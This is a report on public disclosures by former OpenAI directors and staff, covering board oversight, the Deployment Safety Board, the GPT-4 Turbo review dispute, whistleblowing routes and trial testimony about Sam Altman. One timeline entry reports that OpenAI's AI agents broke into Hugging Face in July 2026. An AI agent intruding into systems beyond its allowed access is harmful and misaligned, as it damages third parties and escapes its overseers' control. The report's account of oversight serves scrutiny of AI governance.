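# Public disclosure by former AI company directors and staff about safety, and the limits of internal accountability

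## Who oversees an AI company, and what counts as disclosure

Since 2023, former directors and employees of artificial intelligence companies have said publicly that company leaders misled the people meant to oversee them, or neglected safety work. Most of these accounts concern OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and some concern Anthropic, a rival whose founders came from OpenAI. The companies dispute many of these accounts. Few outsiders can inspect how the companies test powerful models before release, so most public knowledge of the testing comes from the companies or from people who have worked there.

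An overseer is a person or body with a duty to check a company's leaders, such as a board of directors, a safety committee or a regulator. Disclosure means sharing non-public information, or a concern, with someone outside the management chain. A whistleblower is a current or former insider who discloses what they believe to be wrongdoing or serious danger. Overseers need whistleblowers more when they can find out little without them, which is often true of a board of directors.

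### What a board can see

A board appoints the chief executive, can dismiss them, and approves the largest decisions. Most directors are part-time. They have other jobs, meet a handful of times a year and don't work alongside the staff. They learn about the company mainly from papers and presentations prepared by the chief executive's team, and the chief executive usually has a say in the agenda and in which employees get to speak. Helen Toner, a director of OpenAI until November 2023, called the chief executive a board's "main conduit to the company" in a 2024 interview transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*.

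Even an honest chief executive can leave directors poorly informed, because summaries omit whatever seemed minor at the time. A dishonest one is hard to catch, because directors who doubt the chief executive would normally have to ask that same person for the facts.

Companies have long had this problem with money and have remedies for it. An outside auditor compares the accounts with invoices and bank statements. Many large companies also have an internal audit team. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) explains that team's role with the Three Lines Model, a common way to divide risk work. The staff who make and sell the product have the basic responsibility for its risks. Specialist teams, such as compliance, help and challenge them. Internal audit is independent of senior management and tells the board whether the rest of the risk work is effective.

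Schuett argues that developers of the most advanced models need an internal audit team, partly to give directors a more accurate picture of the risk. He concedes that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that auditors are only useful if they can recognise bad practice. The studies he cites link internal audit to benefits such as better fraud prevention, but they concern companies in general. He found no study of how internal audit would work at a frontier AI developer, so the case for it there rests on analogy. The analogy is fairly good, since the information problem is the same.

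Safety is harder to check than money. A safety process is a formal step, such as a review, test or sign-off, that a model must pass before the company trains it further, uses it internally or releases it. A false sales figure will eventually conflict with the bank balance, but a skipped safety test may never be discovered. The released model looks the same to a director whether the company ran the test, ran half of it, or ran it and ignored the result. The evidence is in internal documents and the memories of the staff involved. Someone may investigate if the model later does visible harm, but a company could skip a test many times before that happened.

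When only staff can see a safety process, a director who wants to know whether it took place must rely almost entirely on management or on an employee willing to go around management. Toner alleges that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the board inaccurate information about the few safety processes the company had.

### OpenAI's board in 2023 and now

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to pay for larger research, which the nonprofit controlled from the start, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. By 2023, a nonprofit board therefore controlled a fast-growing business with outside investors. The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?* explains that investors in a business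 controlled by a nonprofit can take a share of the profits, but typically get no seat on the board and no vote on who sits there.

The directors owed their duty to the mission, not to the investors. This gave them unusual formal freedom, including the power to dismiss Altman in November 2023 without asking shareholders, but no additional way to find out what was happening inside the company.

OpenAI's nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation since 28 October 2025. It controls OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a company that must pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit). The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. It owns 26% of the shares, Microsoft owns roughly 27%, and staff and other investors own the rest. Nearly all of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board.

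The OpenAI Foundation's right to appoint directors comes from special voting rights, not from the size of its 26% stake. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, a critical opinion piece, points out that a Class N share would let the Foundation keep control of the board even if it sold its whole stake. The Fletcher School misreads the 26% as meaning that the Foundation gave up nearly three-quarters of its control.

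KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, holds a special class of Anthropic stock that lets it elect a majority of the company's directors. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters.

### Deployment Safety Boards and safety frameworks

Two kinds of safety machinery come up again and again in the disputes about OpenAI.

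The Deployment Safety Board was a joint committee of OpenAI and Microsoft, not a board of directors, and it reviewed certain models and features before release. Microsoft described it in a policy paper for the UK government's 2023 AI Safety Summit. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or before either company deployed it further. The committee relied on written reports from staff on how they had identified, measured and reduced risks, using adversarial testing and outside evaluations where they thought these appropriate. The companies set up the process in 2021 and used it on several models, including GPT-4. After the committee's review, Microsoft ran a separate safety review of the finished product.

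This arrangement let a second company see what OpenAI was doing, which most internal reviews do not allow. But the companies' own teams prepared the papers, and a member of OpenAI's nonprofit board would presumably know that a model had gone through the review only if someone told them.

In a safety framework, a company sets out which dangers it will test for, how much risk it will accept and who decides. OpenAI published one on 18 December 2023, a month after the board dismissed Altman. It covered dangers such as cyberattacks and nuclear threats, according to The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023). In the passage quoted by ETV Bharat, an advisory group drawn from several parts of the company reviews the safety reports and sends them "concurrently to Leadership and the Board of Directors". Leadership decides, and the board may reverse the decision.

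"Concurrently" here means that directors receive the report itself when the executives do, so they don't have to rely on an executive's summary. This makes the board less dependent on management, but some dependence remains because a report can only cover tests that somebody ran and wrote down.

OpenAI's board added a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. After a 90-day review, the company announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* that this would become an independent oversight committee of the board. DailyAI's *OpenAI board forms Safety and Security Committee* (2024) reported that, around the time it formed the committee, OpenAI also said it would not release a new model that crossed the "Medium" risk level in its framework until safeguards brought the score back down. A statement like that is a promise by the company, and whether breaking it has legal consequences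 is a separate question.

### The routes of disclosure

An insider who thinks that something is wrong has a number of people to tell, at growing distances from management.

An employee's manager is the nearest recipient, but telling a manager is not yet disclosure because the information stays within management. An internal channel might be a hotline, a compliance office or an internal audit team (Schuett suggests internal audit as a contact point for whistleblowers). Whether it counts as outside management depends on who reads the reports, and a hotline whose reports go no further than the chief executive does not. The board comes next and is the only recipient inside the company that can dismiss the chief executive. By Toner's account, two executives went to the directors in October 2023 and supported their claims about Altman with screenshots and documents.

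Regulators and legislatures oversee an AI company from outside. Regulators can often demand documents, and a legislature can take testimony under oath. Much whistleblower law concerns reports to government. A disclosure is protected if the law forbids an employer to punish the person who made it.

An outside evaluator is an organisation that examines a company's models or conduct without belonging to the company. The best known is METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. Evaluators may understand the technology better than a regulator does, but they generally need the company's permission to do their work. When Anthropic agreed in the autumn of 2026 to give METR staff "employee-like access", it told its own employees not to share model architectures, the internal designs of its models, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their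 jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. In that respect, an evaluator working in the company's office is closer to management than a state agency is, and the ordering is only rough.

Insiders can also go to the press. A reporter can check one insider's account against another's and keep names out of print, but readers then cannot judge the sources for themselves. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* describes a November 2026 Axios report on unreleased models that cited more than two dozen sources and kept the employees who voiced alarm anonymous. Finally, insiders can address the public directly through an open letter, an essay or an interview, usually under their own names, but competitors will also learn what they disclose.

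Disclosure further outside the company reaches people who depend less on its leaders but can also do less with the information. A newspaper reader, unlike a director, cannot vote to dismiss the chief executive or look up the documents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. It recommends whistleblower protections and legal safe harbours for outside evaluators as ways to learn more than developers choose to publish.

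### Four kinds of disclosure that people confuse

A statute might require an AI company to report serious security incidents to a state agency within fifteen days. If the executives decide to conceal one, an engineer who tells the agency is reporting a breach of the law.

Now suppose the company has published a framework under which no model goes on sale until testers finish checking whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The company then puts a model on sale with the check half done. No statute required the check, so an employee who tells the board is reporting a breach of the company's own promise. The danger may be greater than in the case of the unreported incident, but a law that protects only reports of illegality may not cover the employee, unless the promise also deceived someone the law protects, such as an investor.

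Suppose an AI company trains a model whose reasoning its own safety staff can no longer read. No law forbids this, and the company never promised not to do it. A researcher who resigns and writes a newspaper article about it is warning of a lawful danger. An investigator would have no misconduct to confirm, and other experts could dispute the researcher's prediction. Christiano (2026) gave this sort of warning in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, though he was unusual in having just become an overseer of the company. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that he was not criticising OpenAI's safety practices in particular.

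Finally, an engineer might send the design of the company's next model to a friend at a competitor, hoping for a job. This leaks a trade secret without exposing wrongdoing or warning anyone.

These examples are invented, and real cases are less clear. The researcher who worries about unreadable reasoning can hardly explain the worry to an outside expert without describing some of the design. The company may then treat a warning the researcher meant to give as a leak, and both can be partly right. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, it said that they had mishandled sensitive information, and they replied that they had stayed within their jobs.

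### The main events, November 2023 to November 2026

- 17 November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, saying that he was not "consistently candid" with it, as Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls.
- 21 November 2023: Altman returns, and most of the directors who removed him leave.
- 18 December 2023: OpenAI publishes its safety framework.
- April 2024: OpenAI dismisses the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, which he disputes, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.
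- May 2024: OpenAI's board forms the Safety and Security Committee.
- May 2024: Toner accuses Altman of lying to the board. Bret Taylor, its new chair, replies that a law firm's review found that concerns about product safety were not the basis for the dismissal.
- 17 June 2025: Bommasani and colleagues publish their report, which California's governor had requested.
- 28 October 2025: OpenAI announces its present structure.
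- February 2026: Safety researchers leave OpenAI and Anthropic with public warnings, as Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reports.
- 8 June 2026: News breaks that OpenAI has filed confidentially for a stock market listing, a step that Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*, covers.
- July 2026: OpenAI's AI agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI discloses its part only after Hugging Face announces the breach, according to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah.
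- 9 September 2026: Christiano publishes his statement. In the same week Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a warning, as Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, reports.
- 12 September 2026: Altman calls "employee-like access" for independent evaluators "a great idea".
- 29 September 2026: OpenAI's president signs a voluntary White House accord that includes a commitment to outside auditors or evaluators.
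- 1 October 2026: OpenAI dismisses the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.
- 3 October 2026: Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, has left.
- 9 October 2026: Dent (2026), in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, reports the three researchers' warning of a "chilling" effect on other staff. OpenAI defends the dismissals as a response to a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).
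- 26 October 2026: Anthropic files for a stock market listing with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).
- 19 November 2026: Anthropic becomes a publicly traded company.
- 24 November 2026: Axios reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic consider some unreleased models too dangerous to release. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* adds that they think executives have lost touch with the risks.

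## What OpenAI's former directors say they were not told

Helen Toner made her best-known accusations against Sam Altman about six months after she left OpenAI's board. In *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*, an episode of The TED AI Show released on 28 May 2024, she accused him of withholding information, misrepresenting events at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board". Each of these three charges needs different evidence, but reporters have often described them all as lying.

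### What it means to mislead an overseer

An executive misleads an overseer by knowingly causing, or knowingly failing to correct, a false belief the overseer holds about something it has a duty to check.

The plainest way to do this is to make a false statement. For example, a chief executive might tell the directors that a safety committee has approved a product when he knows it hasn't. Proving the deception requires showing what he said, that it was untrue and that he knew it was untrue. His knowledge is usually the hardest to prove.

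A chief executive can also withhold a material fact, meaning one that would probably have led a reasonable director to ask or decide something different. Silence alone proves very little, because a chief executive leaves out almost everything that happens in a company. An accuser has to show that the chief executive knew the fact, that it mattered given what people knew at the time, and that the directors could have expected to hear it from him.

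A true but partial answer is harder to catch than a false one. Suppose a director asks whether a new model passed its safety tests, and the chief executive truthfully replies that it did very well on the biological weapons tests, but doesn't mention that nobody ran the tests for cyberattacks. A director who checks the answer will find it correct, and may trust the chief executive more afterwards.

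To directors, an honest mistake can look exactly like a lie. If the chief executive unknowingly repeats a subordinate's error, the directors are as misinformed as if he had lied, but he hasn't deceived them, and the sensible response is a correction and better reporting. To tell the two apart, the directors need to know what he had been told before he spoke, which usually means finding a message or the person who briefed him.

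It also matters whom a chief executive deceives. If he deceives his chief technology officer, the board has good reason to doubt him, but he has misled an overseer only if the falsehood reaches one or keeps something from one. Much of the evidence about Altman concerns what he told colleagues rather than overseers. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, testified that her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. She was referring mostly to executives.

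### Who has spoken, and under what conditions

Toner's 2024 interview was not under oath. The sworn evidence comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now owns the rival developer xAI, filed in 2024 over OpenAI's shift toward profit. A jury in Oakland, California, heard the case in spring 2026. Fortune (2026) lists Toner and Tasha McCauley, another director who dismissed Altman, among the witnesses. The jury also saw video depositions, which are sworn testimony recorded before the trial. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports OpenAI's general response that Musk sued mainly to damage a competitor.

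Altman and OpenAI have replied less often to the individual allegations. The TED AI Show sent Altman a transcript of Toner's interview and invited him to respond. A couple of hours later, it received a statement from Bret Taylor, the board's chair, who cited a law firm's review but, as Transformer pointed out, addressed none of her specific claims. Altman said that week that he strongly disagreed with her recollection of events. He or OpenAI has said more about some of the allegations at other times.

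### The launch of ChatGPT

Toner said that when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, "the board was not informed in advance", and that the directors learned of it on Twitter. McCauley testified that Altman had not told the board of the decision to launch, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. "The board" must mean the outside directors here, because Altman, Sutskever and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were both directors and employees, and presumably knew.

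Both women allege that Altman withheld a fact about the launch, not that he said anything false about it, so the charge depends on whether that fact was material. Taylor and a fellow director, Lawrence Summers, responded in The Economist in May 2024 that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. If the launch was seen that way inside the company, Altman may have thought of it as a new way to access an existing model.

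This is a fairly good answer to the charge of deception, since hardly anyone expected ChatGPT to be so successful and it would be unfair to judge the omission by that success. It does less to show that the board was able to oversee the company. Directors with a duty to the public could reasonably expect an email before the company released a new product, whatever model it used. The episode is weak evidence that Altman meant to mislead them, but much better evidence that OpenAI had no routine for telling directors about releases.

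### The OpenAI Startup Fund

Toner said that Altman never told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that invests in young AI companies, although he kept presenting himself as an independent director "with no financial interest in the company". McCauley testified more generally that directors worried about potential conflicts of interest that Altman had not disclosed.

OpenAI told Axios in February 2024 that it had put the fund in Altman's name because this was the quickest way to get started, and that it had always meant the arrangement to be temporary. The company has also said that he had no financial interest in the fund.

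If that is right, Altman owned the fund on paper and stood to gain nothing from it. His statement that he had no financial interest in OpenAI could then be literally true, but it would still leave out his legal ownership of a fund carrying the company's name. Directors consider a colleague's independence when deciding how much weight to give his views and which votes he should stay out of, so they would want to judge for themselves whether that ownership affected it. If he did stand to gain, the statement was false. Toner's account alone isn't enough to determine whether he did.

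This omission looks more clearly material than the one about ChatGPT. It was clear at the time that the other directors should know about a director's ownership of an affiliated fund. The undisclosed fact was also about Altman himself, so he can't easily blame a poor briefing from his staff.

### The attempt to remove Toner

In October 2023 Toner and her co-authors published a research paper for policymakers. It seemed critical of OpenAI and more favourable to Anthropic, and it appeared while the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI. Toner said Altman then began "lying to other board members" to try to force her out.

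The exact nature of Toner's objection matters because a chief executive may tell other directors that he thinks one of them has harmed the company. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was then chief scientist and a director, testified on 1 October 2025 that he had thought the paper was a strange thing for a director to publish. He called it "not far from obviously inappropriate", and said he had discussed with Altman whether Toner should be asked to leave and had at one point supported the idea. This view was not confined to Altman's friends, since Sutskever voted soon afterwards to dismiss him.

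According to TechCrunch's summary, McCauley testified that Altman lied to another director about her intentions, giving the impression that she wanted Toner off the board. McCauley is the best witness to her own intentions, but unless she was there, she is not a first-hand witness to what Altman told the other director. A complete case would need that director's account, and preferably a written message. It would also have to rule out that McCauley had said something mildly critical of Toner's paper and Altman had read more into it than she meant.

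If the accounts are accurate, though, Altman made a false statement to the board about its own membership. A director who believes a colleague has already turned against Toner may give way when he would otherwise have resisted. Altman has answered this point more directly than the others. In March 2024 he publicly apologised, saying that when he believed a former board member was harming OpenAI, he should have handled the situation "with more grace and care". He did not say that he had told anyone anything untrue.

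Toner thinks the press made too much of the paper. She said that by late October 2023 the directors were already seriously discussing whether to dismiss Altman, and that the episode further damaged their trust in him.

She also said that Altman had a history of such trouble. According to her, he had been fired from Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, and managers at Loopt, his first company, had twice asked its board to remove him for what they called "deceptive and chaotic behavior". Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, replied within days that the firm had not fired Altman but had asked him to choose between it and OpenAI. She had not worked at either company and was repeating press reports, so these claims add little to her account of what she saw as a director.

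### "Inaccurate information" about safety

The allegation most directly about safety is also the vaguest. Toner said that "on multiple occasions" Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes OpenAI had, and that the directors therefore could not tell how well these worked or what needed to change. She gave no example on the podcast, and "inaccurate" leaves open whether Altman knew the information was wrong.

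Later reporting and testimony add detail about three episodes. They are easy to confuse because each involves a version of GPT-4 and the Deployment Safety Board, the joint OpenAI and Microsoft committee that reviewed certain models before release. They differ in who did what and in whom, if anyone, Altman is said to have misled.

According to an article of 28 March 2025 by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told the directors at a board meeting in the winter of 2022 that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof, Hagey wrote, and found that the safety board had approved only one.

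This is the only one of the three cases in which the alleged false statement was made directly to the board. It would be an honest mistake if, say, a colleague had told Altman that all three had been approved, but not if he knew the true number. Hagey's account is journalism, not testimony. Toner told 80,000 Hours that two later accounts of the dismissal, one of them a book by the journalist Karen Hao, were "in broad strokes" about right, though she would not vouch for every detail.

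Boards seldom ask for proof, but Toner did. She did not have to decide whether she trusted Altman, because she could check the record, and it contradicted what he had said.

Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on its safety-focused AGI readiness team, testified about the test in Oakland. She said the model itself posed no huge risk, but she worried about the precedent because the company would need reliable safety processes as its models grew more powerful.

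The complaint about OpenAI's leaders is that they did not tell the board about the deployment. Microsoft made the deployment, so Altman did not necessarily break a rule himself. In Hagey's account, the independent directors found out only because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned the deployment during the meeting.

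If Altman knew of the test by the time of the meeting, not telling the directors about it would be withholding a material fact. It is hard to dispute that the test was material, because OpenAI's partner had bypassed the only formal review the two companies shared, and the directors would surely have wanted to ask how. Campbell's view that the model was not very dangerous doesn't change this, because a director would be asking whether the review worked. First-hand evidence of what Altman knew, and when, is missing.

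OpenAI announced **GPT-4 Turbo**, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, in November 2023, roughly a year after the India test. Altman allegedly said the legal department had cleared the model to skip the Deployment Safety Board. Three people have testified about this under oath, which makes it the best documented of the episodes.

### GPT-4 Turbo in detail

In a video deposition that the court played in May 2026, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had determined that a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No."

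Peters does not name the model. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies it as GPT-4 Turbo, citing The New Yorker. Lawyers' questions to Sutskever in his deposition match this.

After speaking to Altman, Murati put the same question to Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, or chief lawyer. She testified that there was "misalignment" between what Kwon and Altman told her. As a precaution, she made sure the model went to the Deployment Safety Board.

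| Witness | What they said about the legal clearance | How they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Mira Murati, then chief technology officer | Altman told her that the legal department had said the model needed no review, and this was untrue | Altman told her himself, and she then asked Kwon |
| Tasha McCauley, then a director | Altman wrongly said that the legal department had told him the model needed no review before its launch in India | Probably from others |
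| Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist and a director | His 2023 memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion, but he now says that he lacked first-hand knowledge | Murati's word and her screenshots |

Sutskever's memo for the independent directors, written in the autumn of 2023, included a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Under questioning in 2025, he said that all the screenshots in that section came from Murati and that he had never spoken to Kwon about the matter. He didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the Deployment Safety Board. Asked whether Altman had supported or opposed a review, he said he had thought he knew at the time but had since realised that he didn't. He said he had learned no new facts that changed his view, only "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

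McCauley's version is the most puzzling, because press accounts of her deposition connect GPT-4 Turbo with a launch in India. Campbell's testimony about India concerned a version of GPT-4 that Microsoft deployed through Bing. Either McCauley or a reporter confused two episodes. If Altman gave the false account to the directors, McCauley may have heard it from him. But it seems more likely that she learned of it from the memo Sutskever sent her, which covers the same claim.

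The three accounts probably all rest on one first-hand witness, Murati, who had screenshots. Sutskever relied on her, and McCauley probably relied on her or Sutskever. Murati's account is still respectable evidence because she spoke under penalty of perjury, checked the claim at the time, and seems not to have wanted Altman removed over it. She described her criticism of him as "completely management related" and criticised the board for dismissing him. However, she now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab.

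Murati knows what Altman and Kwon each told her, but she did not hear what Kwon had told Altman. Kwon might have made a loose remark that Altman took as clearance, or Altman might have heard from a different lawyer. Hagey's article partly addresses this by reporting that the company's top lawyer told Murati he had said no such thing, but Altman could still have misunderstood him. Peters writes that Altman lied to Murati, while Futurism's *Under Oath* says he "incorrectly told her". On Murati's testimony alone, Futurism's wording is better, because her "No" establishes that she thinks the statement was untrue, but only Altman, Kwon or their messages could establish whether Altman knew.

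The best available evidence indicates that GPT-4 Turbo did get its safety review. Murati says that she made sure of it, and she was in a position to know. Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended otherwise when he questioned David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid as an expert witness. Molo said that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer replied that a board cannot accept such conduct. But his role was to assume that Molo's facts were true and say what would follow from them, so his answer is no evidence that the review didn't happen. Murati's testimony contradicts Molo on this point, though Musk's side had good reason to welcome the rest of it.

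The claim that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review is therefore probably false. The remaining allegation is that Altman gave a colleague an untrue reason to skip the review, and that the colleague checked it.

This is also an odd case of misleading an overseer under the definition above, because Altman was speaking to Murati, who worked for him. The overseers were the Deployment Safety Board and the directors. If Murati had believed him, the safety board would have had no chance to examine the model, and the directors would not have known of the omission. At worst, Altman tried and failed to keep the model from an overseer by making a false statement to a subordinate. If he simply misunderstood his lawyer, he made an ordinary mistake that a colleague corrected.

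### Whether the cases add up

Toner expected this sort of objection. She said Altman could always come up with "some kind of innocuous sounding explanation" for any single case, but she argued that after years of such cases, the four directors who dismissed him could no longer believe what he told them.

In every episode that the former directors describe, the error or omission left Altman with less scrutiny than he would otherwise have had. This is some evidence against carelessness, because honest mistakes should sometimes lead to more scrutiny. A careless chief executive would sometimes tell the board that a review was outstanding when the committee had already finished it, or disclose a conflict of interest that turned out not to exist. The more episodes there are with this pattern, the less likely it is that carelessness explains all of them.

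The former directors chose which cases to describe. Nobody has counted the times Altman told them something accurate and inconvenient, and former directors are unlikely to complain in an interview that a chief executive was too cautious. The cases are also not fully independent. OpenAI may have failed to tell the board about both ChatGPT and India because it had grown quickly and had never set up a routine for informing its board. If so, several omissions would be much less surprising than if each had a separate cause.

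The pattern seems to justify distrust better than it proves a lie on any particular day, and distrust may have been all the directors needed. A board can decide that it has lost confidence in an executive without establishing what he knew when he spoke, which a court must do to find fraud. McCauley told the court that the directors did not have "a high degree of confidence at all" in the information reaching them.

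### What the directors would have needed to see

To find the GPT-4 Turbo problem without anyone coming forward, the board would have had to discover both that a model might reach the public without a review and that the chief executive had given a false account of legal advice.

To find releases that the Deployment Safety Board had not approved, the directors would have needed a dated list of every planned release from the product and engineering teams, and a record of what the Safety Board had reviewed and approved. To be of much use, that record would have had to come directly from the Safety Board, preferably with the agreement of its Microsoft members, and not through Altman's office. A director could then have compared the two in perhaps an hour a month. Toner seems to have done something similar by hand with the three enhancements, and it worked. The outside directors would also have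 learned about ChatGPT from these lists. They would have learned about the India test only if the lists covered Microsoft's deployments as well as OpenAI's.

However, a director comparing these lists would have found nothing to question about GPT-4 Turbo. Murati had already sent the model for review, so the lists would have shown a planned release and a matching approval.

The false account of the legal advice appeared only in exchanges between Altman and Murati, and the evidence against it only in exchanges between Murati and Kwon. To discover it without a complaint from Murati or Kwon, the directors would have needed an existing rule that no model could skip the Deployment Safety Board unless the general counsel authorized it in writing, with reasons, and sent the directors a copy at the same time. Murati could then have asked for the document, and the directors would have noticed if a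 model appeared on the release list with neither an approval nor an exemption. Altman could still have misremembered or misstated Kwon's view, but nobody could have acted on his account.

The rule would have depended on Kwon. A general counsel represents the company, not its chief executive, but he normally reports to the chief executive, and it is uncomfortable to send the board a written opinion that contradicts one's manager. Directors who wanted to rely on Kwon would have needed to meet him regularly without Altman present.

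The directors heard about GPT-4 Turbo because Murati gave screenshots to Sutskever, who put them in a memo. Independent directors had asked him for supporting material, probably at the prompting of one of them, Adam D'Angelo. The directors then had details that the lists could not have given them, including the name of the lawyer, Kwon, who could confirm or deny the story. Sutskever did not speak to Kwon, and he recalled no discussion with the other directors about speaking to the people he had named. Kwon could have given them a second first-hand account of the advice, including anything he had said that Altman might honestly have misunderstood.

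## How well the allegations have been tested

Three weeks after OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to answer their concerns. Two magazine reporters and the lawyers on both sides of Musk's lawsuit have since examined many of the same events.

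These inquiries have different strengths and limits. A law firm working for the company can read internal messages and question staff, but the company chooses what to publish. Reporters can interview people who would only speak anonymously, but readers then have to trust the reporters' judgement. A witness under oath risks prosecution for lying and has to answer the other side's lawyer, but the lawyers ask only about matters they think will help their case. A verdict settles the legal question put to the jury, which may not be the question other people care about.

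### The review that OpenAI commissioned

Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers joined OpenAI's board when Altman returned, and formed a special committee to oversee a review of his dismissal. OpenAI (2023) announced on 8 December that the committee had interviewed several law firms and picked two WilmerHale lawyers, Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin. OpenAI's lawyer later asked Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, whether he had any reason to doubt that Taylor and Summers were independent. He said no, but added that he had been too far removed to judge the integrity of the investigation.

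By OpenAI's account, the lawyers who conducted the review read more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with former directors and executives. They examined the management and governance issues raised with the old board, plus others they found. They also knew what the accusation was. Toner and McCauley said in a joint statement, printed in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024), that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

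On 8 March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings. The firm had concluded that a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman led to the dismissal, that the directors had acted within their discretion, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The board declared full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman rejoined the board. Taylor called the decision unanimous, which presumably includes Adam D'Angelo, who was still a director and had voted to dismiss Altman less than four months earlier. D'Angelo's support would count in Altman's favour, since he had received Sutskever's memo, but it isn't decisive, because a director could think Altman unreliable and still think OpenAI was better off with him.

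"Did not mandate removal" is also a low bar. A chief executive's conduct can justify dismissal without requiring it, and a board might reasonably keep someone who had told it several untrue things.

According to the summary, WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public statement of 17 November, which accused Altman of not being "consistently candid", "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". This helps the former directors, because it means the lawyers accepted that they sincerely believed the accusation and dismissed him for that reason. OpenAI published nothing that shows whether the lawyers thought the belief was correct.

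Taylor has relied more on another finding, that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. He told reporters that it was "simply a breakdown in trust", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). This is compatible with Toner's account, because a director who learns that the chief executive has miscounted the safety approvals may stop trusting what he tells her without fearing the product itself. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, pointed out that OpenAI did not explain what had caused the loss of trust. WilmerHale might have examined the three GPT-4 enhancements and found that Altman made an honest mistake or that Toner was right, or it might not have reached a view.

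OpenAI never published a full report, and one may not exist. OODA Loop wrote that the lawyers submitted their report on the day of the announcement, but Tech Brew, summarising a 2026 investigation by The New Yorker, wrote that the review produced no written report. OpenAI said only that WilmerHale "briefed" the committee several times. Some of The New Yorker's sources said that the review was designed to limit transparency. A more ordinary explanation is that companies often prefer to hear such findings aloud because opponents in a lawsuit may obtain a written report. Without a written report, regulators and directors who joined the board later would have had no document to read.

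### What Sutskever knew for himself

The most detailed case against Altman from inside the company is Sutskever's memo to the independent directors. OpenAI's lawyers had a chance to challenge it when Sutskever was deposed in San Francisco on 1 October 2025.

On the first page of the 52-page memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever thought Altman should be dismissed. He sent the memo to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he felt that if Altman knew about the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever also wrote a similar memo about Brockman. Sutskever's lawyers had a copy, but Musk's side had not received it by the day of the deposition.

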